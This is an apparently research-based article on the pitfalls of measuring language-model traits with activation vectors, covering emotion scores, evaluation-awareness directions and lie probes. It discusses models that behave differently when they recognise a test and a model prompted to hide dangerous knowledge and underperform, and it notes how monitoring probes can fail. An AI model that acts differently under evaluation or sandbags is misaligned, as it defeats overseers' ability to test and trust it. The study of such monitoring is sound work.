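In Karny and colleagues' tool for previewing a chatbot's character, the unit is the highest or lowest score that deliberately extreme prompts produced. They wrote 25 prompts for each end of each trait, each one to five sentences long. The unit depends on how many prompts they tried. The highest score from 100 prompts will usually exceed the highest from 25, so trying more prompts tends to make every user's chatbot look milder.

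Karny and colleagues found that shorter prompts scored further from zero than longer ones with the same meaning. The most extreme prompt is therefore likely to be short, and a user who writes a long, careful description of an empathetic companion may see a modest empathy score simply because of its length.

Rescaling puts every trait's scores between −1 and 1 but doesn't make them equally reliable. When Karny and colleagues asked for traits at levels from 1 to 5, the requested level accounted for 73–90% of the variation in scores for five traits, including empathy, but only 34% for hallucination. A user who sees 0.5 for both empathy and hallucination can't tell that the hallucination score is much less reliable.

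### Comparing two models

Each model needs its own trait vector, so a researcher comparing two models should fit both vectors in the same way from the same texts or prompts. The researcher should then score both models on the same new texts and name the reference used for each. Scoring each model only on its own replies mixes differences in how the models write with differences in how they represent what they read.

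One way to get comparable numbers is to use positions instead of distances, such as how far the default answers lie along the line from cold to warm. This is the weight in PVNI, and it has no units to reconcile. But it assumes that both models follow the prompts equally well. The second half of the worked example could equally describe a different model that only partly adopted the cold character. The two models' neutral answers would be at the same point, but the scores would still be 70 and 55.

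The judge's ratings are supposed to correct for this. A half-hearted performance gets a higher rating, which raises the bottom of the scale for that model. The correction works only if the ratings rise linearly with position, and in the example they don't. Comparing contrasts is often safer. We can say that grief raises the sadness score more than tax questions do in both models without a common zero or unit, although both vectors must measure sadness.

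### Comparing one model before and after training

When the two models are the same model at two stages of training, they have the same coordinates and can share a trait vector. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* offers some evidence for this approach. It extracted trait vectors from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and used them to steer later versions. Vectors from early in training still changed the finished chat model's behaviour in the expected way.

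The alternative is to fit a new vector at each stage. This allows for changes in how the model represents the trait, but the result also depends on how easy the trait is to elicit. In the same study, the effect for "evil" appeared to grow after the model learned to follow instructions. The paper attributes this to easier extraction, since a model that follows instructions produces clearer examples of evil replies when asked. It considers a real change in the trait unlikely.

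A shared vector has a different weakness, because training moves activations for reasons unrelated to the trait. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured this in 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each trained to show a different trait, by averaging each version's change in activations over 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of changes had positive cosines, largely because of a shared direction that carried about 52% of each change's length. Even traits with opposite behaviour did not appear as opposite directions.

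If the shared part is 52% of the length, two changes with nothing else in common would have a cosine of about 0.27. The shared part could also affect trait scores. Suppose training moves the average activation by 10 units, 5.2 of them along the shared direction, and the warmth vector has a cosine of 0.3 with that direction. The warmth score rises by about 1.6 even if the training had nothing to do with warmth. A good control is a copy of the model trained for the same time on unrelated material. The warmth-trained model's score should rise by more than the control's.

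Researchers can separate a change in what the model writes from a change in how it processes text by giving each version both sets of replies. Here is a hypothetical result, with the vector and the zero taken from the original model:

| | Replies written before training | Replies written after training |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from the original model | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Activations from the trained model | 1.4 | 2.9 |

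A before-and-after comparison would show a rise from 1.0 to 2.9. Of that, 1.5 points come from the new replies, which score higher in both versions. The other 0.4 appears even when the text is identical. It could be a real change in how the model represents warmth, or general drift. Scoring the same encyclopedia passages in both versions would help distinguish the two, because drift that affects all text should also raise those scores by about 0.4.

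### A disclosed baseline in a system card

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the new model, includes emotion scores and states what counts as zero. The emotion vectors came from stories about characters' emotions, as in the earlier work on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic wrote 450 questions about the model's circumstances, such as "How do you feel about this conversation ending?", and recorded the activation just before each reply. It subtracted the activations for simple factual questions, then averaged the scores within six groups of emotions, including sadness and joy. For comparison, it scored prompts in which a user expressed mild distress.

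In most earlier Claude models, questions about the model's situation gave a profile similar to that for distressed users, with more sadness and less joy than factual questions. In Mythos Preview, distressed users produced clearly more sadness than questions about itself. The card also gives some figures, from which one can work out the scores with another zero:

| Questions about the model's circumstances | Zero: factual questions | Zero: distressed users |
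|---|---|---|
| Sadness | +0.014 | −0.043 |
| Joy | −0.004 | +0.028 |

The model looks very slightly sad about its situation when factual questions are the zero point, and cheerful when distressed users are. Because Anthropic disclosed the baseline and the gap, readers can see that both descriptions fit the same measurements.

The result could mean that Mythos Preview represents its own situation less negatively than earlier models did, or that it represents users' distress more negatively. To distinguish these explanations, Anthropic added a third set of prompts, which consisted of demanding tasks. In Mythos Preview, joy was nearly the same for these tasks as for questions about itself, while in the other models it was notably higher for the tasks. This favours the first explanation, provided that the tasks themselves evoke similar joy in all the models. The argument uses contrasts within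 each model, so it doesn't require one model's unit of joy to equal another's.

Anthropic also reworded 90 of the questions to sound positive. The sadness score fell from 0.014 to 0.007 and the joy score rose from −0.004 to 0. These changes are small compared with the gap between the scores for these questions and those for distressed users, so the wording matters less here than the choice of baseline. As it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic cautions against interpreting the scores as a lasting state of the model.

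Elsewhere the card gives emotion scores in standard deviations. In one transcript, a tool returned no output and the model tried 847 times to get around the problem. The score for "frustrated" peaked early, and the score for "desperate" rose gradually. Like the fear scores for Scherbakov and colleagues' coding agents, these standardized scores show when each emotion rose. They could show that the model was more desperate than in ordinary coding sessions only if the mean and standard deviation came from such sessions.

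Emotion scores are not a fixed part of these reports. The welfare chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) has no separate section on them. It covers interviews, preferences and the emotions the model expresses in its text.

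## Prompt format and genre mistaken for a disposition

A good zero point and unit don't help if the trait vector measures something other than the trait. The clearest cases come from research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Developers worry about this because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Researchers often look for evaluation awareness by comparing activations on benchmark questions with activations on real chats. But benchmarks consist largely of multiple-choice questions and tidy maths problems, while users type loose requests, so a direction that separates the two may have little to do with testing.

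### How format gets into a direction

Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is 4 for a multiple-choice prompt and 0 for a chat. The second is 1 if the model classifies the prompt as a test and 0 if it doesn't. If every test prompt is multiple choice, every deployment prompt is a chat, and the model classifies them all correctly, the mean activation is (4, 1) for test prompts and (0, 0) for deployment prompts, so their difference is (4, 1).

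| Prompt | Activation | Dot product with (4, 1) | Dot product with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice test | (4, 1) | 17 | 1 |
| Multiple-choice request from a user | (4, 0) | 16 | 0 |
| Test in the form of a chat | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary chat | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The vector (4, 1) separates multiple-choice tests from ordinary chats perfectly. But with a threshold at the midpoint, 8.5, it labels a user's multiple-choice request as a test and a chat-like test as ordinary use. Adding more prompts of the original two kinds or using logistic regression cannot fix this, because the data would still contain no multiple-choice requests from users and no chat-like tests.

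Adding the two missing kinds of prompt fixes the problem. With equal numbers of all four kinds, the test prompts average (2, 1) and the deployment prompts average (2, 0), so format cancels and the difference is (0, 1). In the Feature Stories study, the two sides of each contrast also always had the same format, and switching formats changed the vectors' direction only slightly.

### A direction for recognising tests

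Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, extracted mean-difference directions from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their preferred direction came from 203 questions, such as whether the model was aware of being evaluated, each with the options "Yes" and "No". They recorded the activation at the answer once for each option and took the mean difference between the two. Each option was labelled A as often as B, so the letter's effect cancelled out. To score a new prompt, they projected the activation at every token onto the direction and averaged the results.

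They tested the direction on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, some typical of testing and some of deployment, and compared it with simpler ways of ranking the same prompts:

| Ranking based on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean-difference direction | 0.816 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Prompt length | 0.584 |
| Random directions at the same layer | 0.517 |

The direction clearly does more than measure length or count special characters, although the comparison favours it somewhat because Nguyen and colleagues chose the best of 80 layers using the same dataset. But benchmark prompts share many other features, including answer options, self-contained problems and a textbook style. A direction that responded to all of these could easily beat a classifier that used only one.

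When the researchers read the prompts with the most extreme scores, they noticed that the test-like ones often had more structure. Some real requests, including one to find the three least common values in a list, scored as tests because they resembled maths benchmarks. Every prompt in a set about insider trading also scored as test-like, as did 94% of those in a set about deliberate underperformance, but only 37% of those in a set of short scenarios that tempt the model to lie. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that models may find many safety tests artificial. The scores could also reflect the prompts' format, since those in the insider-trading set are long, scripted transcripts.

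The direction had little effect on behaviour in the one case the researchers tried. A prompt that told the model to hide dangerous knowledge lowered its accuracy on hazardous questions from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the direction recovered less than 5% of the loss, whereas a few sentences telling the model it was in deployment recovered 83%. The researchers suspect that the model didn't use this representation when it underperformed.

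### Varying context, genre and format separately

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, added the two missing kinds of prompt. The usual two were questions from three standard benchmarks and opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. The deployment prompts in benchmark format were ShareGPT requests that a language model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The tests in conversational format were the first lines of the dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversations.

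Length could have given the answer away, because the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the chats only 113. Devbunova therefore sampled chats to match the lengths of the benchmark questions, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. She then trained logistic regression on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that the classifier labelled "evaluation" at layer 24:

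| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | Chats | Chats in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chats only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

With the usual training data, the classifier labelled almost every chat in benchmark format as an evaluation. The other layers gave nearly identical results.

A further rewrite separated format from genre and showed that format affected the classifier's labels far more. The classifier labelled almost none of the chats as evaluations when the language model made them formal and academic but left them free-form, compared with 88–91% when it made them both formal and benchmark-like.

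The language model filled in answers in some of the first rewrites, which almost hid the effect. With those answers present, the classifier labelled only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations, compared with 94–95% after they were removed. Controls made by a language model therefore need to be checked for confounds that the model introduced.

The 94.5% figure depends on a threshold, so it doesn't prove that the classifier detects only format. In the toy example, a user's multiple-choice request scores 16 and a multiple-choice test scores 17. Both are far above the midpoint, but the test still scores higher. The AUROC on benchmark-format prompts alone would show whether the classifier tends to rank tests above requests.

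The success of the classifier trained on all four kinds is also open to doubt. Both sets of deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, so it may have learned what ShareGPT users ask about. The opening line of a dialogue may contain no sign of a test. If so, the fact that the classifier labelled every MuTual line as an evaluation suggests that it recognised the source. Devbunova describes these lines as only an approximation to a conversational test, and the study covers a single model. Its evidence against the usual training data is much stronger than its evidence for a signal that doesn't depend on format.

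Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used Devbunova's controlled prompts in a wider study of open models. They first asked the models to judge whether a prompt was a test. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC was 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but 0.508 on the controlled prompts, where the best model reached only 0.622. Models that did better on ordinary transcripts did not tend to do better on the controlled prompts (rank correlation −0.18, not significant). A ranking of models by evaluation awareness would therefore depend heavily on the choice of prompts.

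Nayan and colleagues also used Nguyen and colleagues' method to build mean-difference directions in ten Gemma models. On the controlled prompts, AUROC was 0.63–0.75 at each model's best layer but only 0.46–0.60 when averaged over layers. Some information about context may well survive the control, but it is hard to say how much. Choosing the best of dozens of layers on the test data inflates the best-layer AUROC, and the doubts about MuTual and ShareGPT apply here too.

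### What lie probes detect

Probes for lying have the same problem. Researchers often collect lies by instructing a model to be dishonest and truthful answers by instructing it to be honest. The instruction then predicts the label perfectly, much as multiple-choice format predicted which prompts were tests.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes on models playing 15 characters who deny well-known facts, among them a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the Star Trek universe. Three models answered the same questions both in character and as a normal assistant, giving 8,916 answers. In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. In the second, the researchers placed both answers after the character's prompt, so that the prompt could no longer reveal which answer was false.

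They also built three tests in which a suspected confound favours the false answer:

- **Likelihood:** A game rewards wrong answers, so the model is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one.
- **Persona belief:** The model plays someone who privately believes, for example, that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt leaves it free to say otherwise.
- **Compliance:** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

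The table gives AUROCs for four of the existing probes and one new probe in Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score the false answer as more truthful.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
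| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the first column, all four existing probes look like reasonable lie detectors. Two of them fall below chance when both answers follow the same prompt, and all four fail the compliance test badly. The probes seem to associate truth with following instructions, which makes sense for a model whose training rewards both.

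The new probe was trained on true and false statements, plus questions where the prompt called for the wrong answer. In those questions, the true answer was neither the compliant one nor the more likely one, so the probe's perfect scores on these two tests are unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on characters absent from its training data is better evidence, although the prompt called for the false answer there too.

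A probe that passes the three tests can still fail in other settings. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three but had an AUROC of 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounds probably remain.

The result also depends on the researchers' definition of a lie, which is any answer that contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant, even if it fits the character. A probe that measured agreement with the character's beliefs would fail this test even if it worked as intended. Its scores would still be a poor guide to whether the model is giving users false information.

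### Why the instruction matters so much

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how much each step in building a deception probe affects its performance. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B the instruction pair explained 71.0%. (These are shares of the variation in how well probes perform; dividing up the variation in a trait score itself would require estimating variance components for the scores.)

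The researchers take this as evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. But the design would give a similar result for almost anything the instructions affect. The same statement follows both instructions, so its content largely cancels in the contrast and changing it should matter little. Only the instructions differ between the two sides, so their wording determines the direction, whether it represents intent, role-play or unusual phrasing. Noël found a similar dependence on wording in directions for recognising tests.

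Individual examples fit poorly with the idea that the probe detects intent to deceive. The probe with the standard instructions flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model prompted to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that this probe may flag honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This is very close to the compliance confound that von Klinski and colleagues later tested.

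Changing a deception probe's instructions can turn an apparent failure into a moderate success. On one set of lies told under pressure, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, while a probe whose instructions described dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. Across ten datasets, the standard probe averaged 0.689 and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. A researcher who reports a "deception score" from one instruction pair has therefore chosen, perhaps unintentionally, which kind of deception to measure.

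### When transfer to new data counts

Some directions work on datasets other than those used to build them, and researchers often cite this as evidence that they have found the trait. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) make a fairly good case of this kind in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They built a direction from only 16 pairs of prompts, matched for topic, style and length. One prompt in a pair might say that the model is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They then tested the direction on prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and real requests from WildChat, another collection of ChatGPT conversations. In all six models, it separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

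Heidari and colleagues think surface features are unlikely to dominate the direction because the pairs match so closely. But they acknowledge that the MASK and WildChat prompts differ in topic, style and length. Those differences can still help a direction from well-matched pairs separate the two sets of prompts. In the text models learn from, tests usually have a recognizable format, so a direction for "evaluation" may slightly reflect that format.

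A slight lean is enough. Suppose the direction has a cosine of only 0.1 with the difference in format, and benchmark prompts and chats are 20 units apart in format. Their scores then differ by 0.1 × 20 = 2 units. If scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the AUROC is

Φ(2 / (2 × √2)) ≈ 0.76

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The direction would pass a test at 0.7 with no help from context at all. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would be so close to a right angle with the format difference that its AUROC would typically be within about 0.05 of chance. Beating random directions therefore shows that a direction is related to something that distinguishes the datasets, but not that the something is context.

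Adding more datasets doesn't help if they all share the confound. Nguyen and colleagues checked their directions on three further benchmarks, covering school maths, graduate science and very difficult questions, and on two collections of user requests and instructions, but each comparison is still between benchmark questions and requests. The vector (4, 1) from the toy example would succeed on every one of these comparisons.

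Changing the format of both groups in the same way is not enough either. Nayan and colleagues trained logistic regression on Gemma 2 9B's activations for prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, then tested it on rewritten versions of other prompts from that dataset. Its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher, even though the model's accuracy at recognising tests fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. They conclude that the model's representation of the difference between the groups survives the rewriting. But the rewrites added the same text to every prompt, such as a demand for an answer in JSON, so whatever had distinguished the two groups before was still there. A mean-difference direction stayed near chance on the same prompts.

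Transfer would be more convincing if the confound were absent from the new data or favoured the wrong answer there. For evaluation awareness, researchers could compare tests with real requests when all of them are multiple choice, then again when all of them are chats. They should fix the layer and the sign of the direction beforehand. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) instead plots how far each layer's AUROC is from 0.5 in either direction, so a vector that consistently scores ordinary requests as more test-like than tests counts as a success. Such reversals occurred in Heidari and colleagues' study, where the AUROC fell below chance at several layers, especially in the Olmo models.

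Lie probes often reverse when the kind of lie changes. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and tested them on four unfamiliar sets of lies. Logistic regression probes at the deeper of two layers had AUROCs of 0.84, 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13. Probes trained within each set, on activations taken after a follow-up question about deception, reached 0.82–1.00. So the activations can contain enough information to identify the lies, but the direction that works for one set doesn't work for another. The AUROC of 0.13 came from cases where the model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. Such denials resemble ordinary refusals, which might explain why the probe rated them as honest.

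Another check is whether the score predicts what the model does. Heidari and colleagues had a judge rate from 0 to 3 how clearly each reply to 1,000 MASK prompts showed awareness of a test. The rank correlation between these ratings and the direction's scores stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. This is weak evidence against the direction, because at least 93.9% of each model's replies were rated 0, leaving little variation to predict. Steering toward the evaluation side raised the average rating by about 0.2 to 1.5 points in three of the four models they steered. Steering with the direction can evidently make a model talk about being tested, even if the score without steering doesn't predict when the model will do so.

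This check is easier with a model that has a known behavioural sign of evaluation awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses one that produces a particular marker in its output. Telling the model that it was in an evaluation made the marker more frequent across datasets, and telling it that it wasn't made the marker almost disappear. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated. "Deployment" may therefore be a poor opposite for "evaluation", even when the format is identical. Researchers can use such a marker to test whether, with the format held constant, prompts with higher scores also produce it more often.

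## Vocabulary, story generators and extraction procedure as sources of error

Even when two sets of texts have identical formats, their vocabulary, their writer and the way the researcher records the activations can affect the measurement. Emotion vectors are a good case for seeing how much these factors matter, because several groups have repeated the original measurement in Claude Sonnet 4.5 while changing some of the factors.

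### How much the words explain

Sofroniew and colleagues told Claude never to use an emotion's name or a direct synonym in its stories, so that the vectors would reflect the emotion and not the word for it. But the stories can still use other words associated with the emotion. In one example story for "desperate", a man has no job, faces arrest and has been left by his wife, and words for such troubles often occur near "desperate" in ordinary text.

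Barenholtz tested how much vocabulary alone can explain, using static word vectors, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. Each story's vector was the average of its words' vectors, so word order had no effect. A small Qwen model wrote the 709 stories about 12 emotions using the original prompt.

Barenholtz built two directions for each emotion. The story direction follows the usual recipe, with the average of the other emotions as the reference. The word direction uses no stories, only the vector for the emotion's name minus the average for the other eleven names. The table shows how well each did on stories about new topics, with three published sets of word vectors:

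| Word vectors | AUROC, story direction | AUROC, word direction | Right emotion, story direction | Right emotion, word direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.838 | 0.752 | 41.5% | 27.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.873 | 0.779 | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| fastText | 0.876 | 0.802 | 51.1% | 31.4% |

The story directions score 0.07 to 0.09 higher than the word directions in AUROC and 14 to 20 percentage points higher in accuracy. Barenholtz concludes that the names alone reproduce most of the evidence. That is fair for AUROC, where the word directions achieve at least three quarters of the story directions' improvement over chance. In accuracy, where chance is 8.3%, they achieve only 54–62% of that improvement.

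Excluding text that names emotions also makes little difference in human writing. On Reddit comments labeled for 27 emotions, averaged word vectors had AUROCs of 0.79–0.82. Dropping every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUROCs by about 0.01.

Barenholtz didn't run a language model on the 709 stories, so the test can't show how much a model would add. For pain, there are figures for both models and word vectors. Other researchers had found a "pain direction" in 25 open models, which separated sentences about pain from controls, including sentences about fear, with AUROCs of 0.91–1.00. Averaged word vectors reached 0.85–0.88 on the same sentences. The pain direction also separated pain from intense positive experiences in every model, while the word vectors reached only 0.66–0.71, so the models evidently make this distinction better than vocabulary alone allows.

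Averaged word vectors also reproduce the effect of changing the comparison texts. When the comparison texts for pain included fearful and unhappy sentences, the models' pain direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with fear. With neutral sentences, the cosine was 0.58. Pain's apparent independence from fear therefore came largely from subtracting the fearful and unhappy sentences.

Averaged word vectors cannot explain some results. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised the Tylenol dose in their test prompt, Claude's score for "terrified" rose, although only one item in the average changed. A baseline that only classifies texts also cannot explain the effects of steering, but vocabulary may matter there too. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) changed how often three open models refused requests by steering them along axes for pleasantness and arousal. They point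 out that the words a model uses to refuse and the words it uses to comply lie in different regions of this space. Steering may therefore make refusals more likely simply by making their words more likely.

### Before the first layer

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* ran a similar test inside Gemma 2 27B by building emotion vectors from the model's input embeddings. The leading component already correlated with human valence ratings at 0.48, compared with 0.72 at layer 31, the study's main layer. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.96, close to the 0.99 at layer 31.

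Across the first 22 layers, the average correlation with valence was about 0.47, almost no higher than for vectors made from a list of the words in each story. It rose to 0.69 only across layers 22 to 26. By this measure, emotion vectors from layer 10 would be no better than the word-list vectors.

Arousal, by contrast, correlated with the second component at 0.18 in the embeddings and 0.67 at layer 31. The replication concludes that the network has to compute arousal in its layers, but the embeddings could already contain it in a later component. At layer 26, the second component alone correlated with arousal at 0.41, while the second and third together reached 0.71. Earlier researchers had also recovered human arousal ratings from static word vectors, although arousal was not among the leading components there either.

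### Where the scores peak

The vectors in the Gemma replication do not seem to detect only emotion words, because they rarely peak on those words. Among the highest-scoring documents, 148 contained the name of the emotion, but the name was the highest-scoring token in only 9 of them.

For 90 of the 171 vectors (52.6%), the highest-scoring token in the whole collection was a number, punctuation mark, space or function word, with no conceptual content. The true share of irrelevant peaks is probably higher, because the replication counted every content word as acceptable. It did so because such words can be ambiguous ("pounding" could describe a heart or a hammer). Random directions peaked on tokens without conceptual content 66% of the time, so the problem is partly one of extreme scores in general, and the emotion vectors do somewhat better than chance.

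Fine distinctions between emotions also disappear at the extremes. Eight vectors for joyful emotions peaked on the same digit in the same chat. The top-20 lists for sixteen vectors representing kinds of fear had 320 places but only 72 different peaks, and the replication describes them as behaving like a single detector of racing hearts.

The passages around the peaks were usually emotional even when the highest-scoring token was not, so a passage's average score is safer to use than its highest score. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever a single token crossed a threshold would be using the vectors where they are least reliable.

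### Two models and two sets of stories

The replication kept Claude as the writer and changed the model that processed the stories. In June 2026, van der Ben and colleagues varied both. Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B each wrote nine stories for every emotion, and each model then processed both sets. The table gives the highest correlation at any layer between the first component and valence ratings, and between the second component and arousal ratings:

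| Model processing the stories | Model that wrote them | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Valence appeared in all four combinations, but arousal depended mainly on which model wrote the stories. Gemma's stories gave better results in both models, which rules out the explanation that each model handles only its own writing well. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and contain more physical signs of arousal, but they have not yet analysed the texts.

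With 171 emotions, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the highest correlation across 30 or 40 layers could easily reach 0.17 by chance. The Apertus stories may therefore have produced no arousal axis on the second component. The arousal axis could have been on the third component, as in Gemma 2.

The valence result is also less secure than the table suggests. When Gemma-4-E4B processed the Apertus stories, the correlation between the first component and valence fell to near zero by layer 18 and recovered only to about 0.2 in the final layers. Someone who had chosen in advance a layer two thirds of the way through the model, as Sofroniew and colleagues did, would probably have found little sign of valence on the first component. The similarities among the emotions changed little over these layers, so valence had probably moved to another component.

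Each model wrote only one set of stories, with just nine per emotion. Scherbakov and colleagues found that two vectors for the same concept, each from eight stories per side, had a typical cosine below 0.5. If the Apertus stories happened to be dull, that would have affected the results for both models. A second set from each writer would show whether the difference comes from the writer or from chance.

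### Reading and writing

Researchers can record activations while a model processes a finished passage or while it writes one. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared the two methods for 20 emotions. Each model processed three prepared passages per emotion to produce the reading vectors and wrote ten stories per emotion to produce the writing vectors.

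Jeong judged the methods by the average cosine between the 20 vectors, taking a lower cosine to mean better separation. Writing gave a lower average than reading in all seven models that allowed a comparison, with averages of 0.36 to 0.63 for writing and 0.60 to 0.67 for reading.

The methods also differed in other ways. The reading vectors came from the last token of a passage and the writing vectors from the middle of a story, and there were more than three times as many stories as passages. The average cosine also depends on the reference. Jeong's writing vectors are an emotion's mean minus the mean for neutral texts. If D is the distance from the neutral mean to the centre of the emotions, and S is the typical distance of an emotion from that centre, then

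average cosine ≈ D² / (D² + S²)

The average is 0.5 when D equals S and 0.8 when D is twice S. Neutral texts in a very different style would therefore make the emotions look less distinct, even though their positions relative to one another had not changed.

The choice of reference also helps explain why Jeong found no negative cosine for opposites such as happy and sad. In SmolLM2, that pair had a cosine of 0.32, while the average pair had 0.36. If the vectors were measured from the centre of the emotions, happy and sad would have a cosine of about −0.1, provided they are otherwise typical.

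### Method, settings and precision

The earlier study had used reduced numerical precision for the writing vectors of its two largest models, with eight bits per number instead of sixteen. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, tried to separate the effect of precision from those of the method and its settings. For each version of the vectors, Jeong listed the similarity of every pair of emotions and then calculated the rank correlation between the lists:

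| What differed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing, both at 16 bits | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Settings for writing, both at 16 bits | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| Precision, both writing | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| Reading at 16 bits or writing at 8 bits | 0.409 | 0.325 |

(The paper describes one set of writing vectors inconsistently. The numbers make sense only if it had 16-bit precision, as here.)

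The settings covered eight choices, including the layer, the token, the number of stories and whether the reference was neutral text or the average of all the emotions. Two studies could both take emotion vectors from generated text and still find unrelated patterns of similarity.

Comparing two published studies would give the result in the last row. A reader who took it as the effect of precision would overstate the agreement in Mistral and understate it in Llama. Jeong therefore warns against attributing a correlation between two studies to any one difference between them.

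The other rows are also partly confounded, because the reading and writing vectors differed in layer, token and reference as well. One set of writing vectors used a single sample from a single prompt, so it may have been mostly noise, which would not correlate with other vectors. The other set used ten samples from each of five prompts, but the model always chose the most probable next token, which normally produces the same story each time for a given prompt. The 50 samples may therefore have contained only about five different stories.

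A useful comparison would be the correlation between two runs of the same procedure, each with new stories. If that were only 0.3, a correlation of 0.3 between reading and writing would not indicate that the two disagree.

The precision row may also reflect differences between the stories, because the model wrote its own at each precision. A tiny numerical change can alter one word, and the rest of the story may then be completely different. Precision may matter much less when the text is fixed. In the Gemma replication, vectors computed from the same stories at 16 and 32 bits had cosines of at least 0.9998, although going down to eight bits is a larger change.

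### What carries over

Valence, the contrast between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, has persisted through the most changes in method. Xing and colleagues found it in vectors from three story generators, two collections of face photographs and two kinds of generated picture, while arousal varied more between sources. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) derived its directions from neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions, then tested them on human-written data. It reports similar emotion subspaces across datasets, languages and writing styles. It is less clear whether valence also persists when switching from reading to writing, because Jeong's correlations cover the whole pattern of similarities rather than valence alone.

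Two vectors for the same emotion can affect a model similarly even when their directions differ widely. In the models that Xing and colleagues studied, text and image vectors for the same emotion had cosines of only 0.15–0.31, or angles of more than 70 degrees. Adding either kind of vector while a model processed a photograph of a face made the model more likely to name the matching emotion and less likely to name the others, and the effects of the two kinds were similar in size. Adding random directions had almost no effect.

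Removing emotion directions can also have only a small effect on a model's own classifications, even when scores along those directions are very informative about sentiment. Khan and colleagues trained classifiers on the emotion scores alone, and these sorted tweets into positive and negative with 89–91% accuracy. The researchers then removed the emotion directions from the activations while the models themselves classified tweets. This lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more in the smaller model, and 1.1 more in the larger one, than removing random directions that changed the activations by about the same amount. For film reviews, the extra losses were 0.7 and 0.6 points, which were not significant.

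### When models agree because they share texts

Models from different companies often represent the relationships between emotions in similar ways. In Jeong's later study, chat models from five families processed the same passages about 21 emotions, and their patterns of similarity between emotions correlated at 0.74–0.92. Jeong suggests that this could come from the way all language models learn, from overlap in their training data or from the way English describes emotion. The shared passages could also be a cause. If those for "guilty" and "reflective" were both set in churches, every model would probably represent the two emotions as similar.

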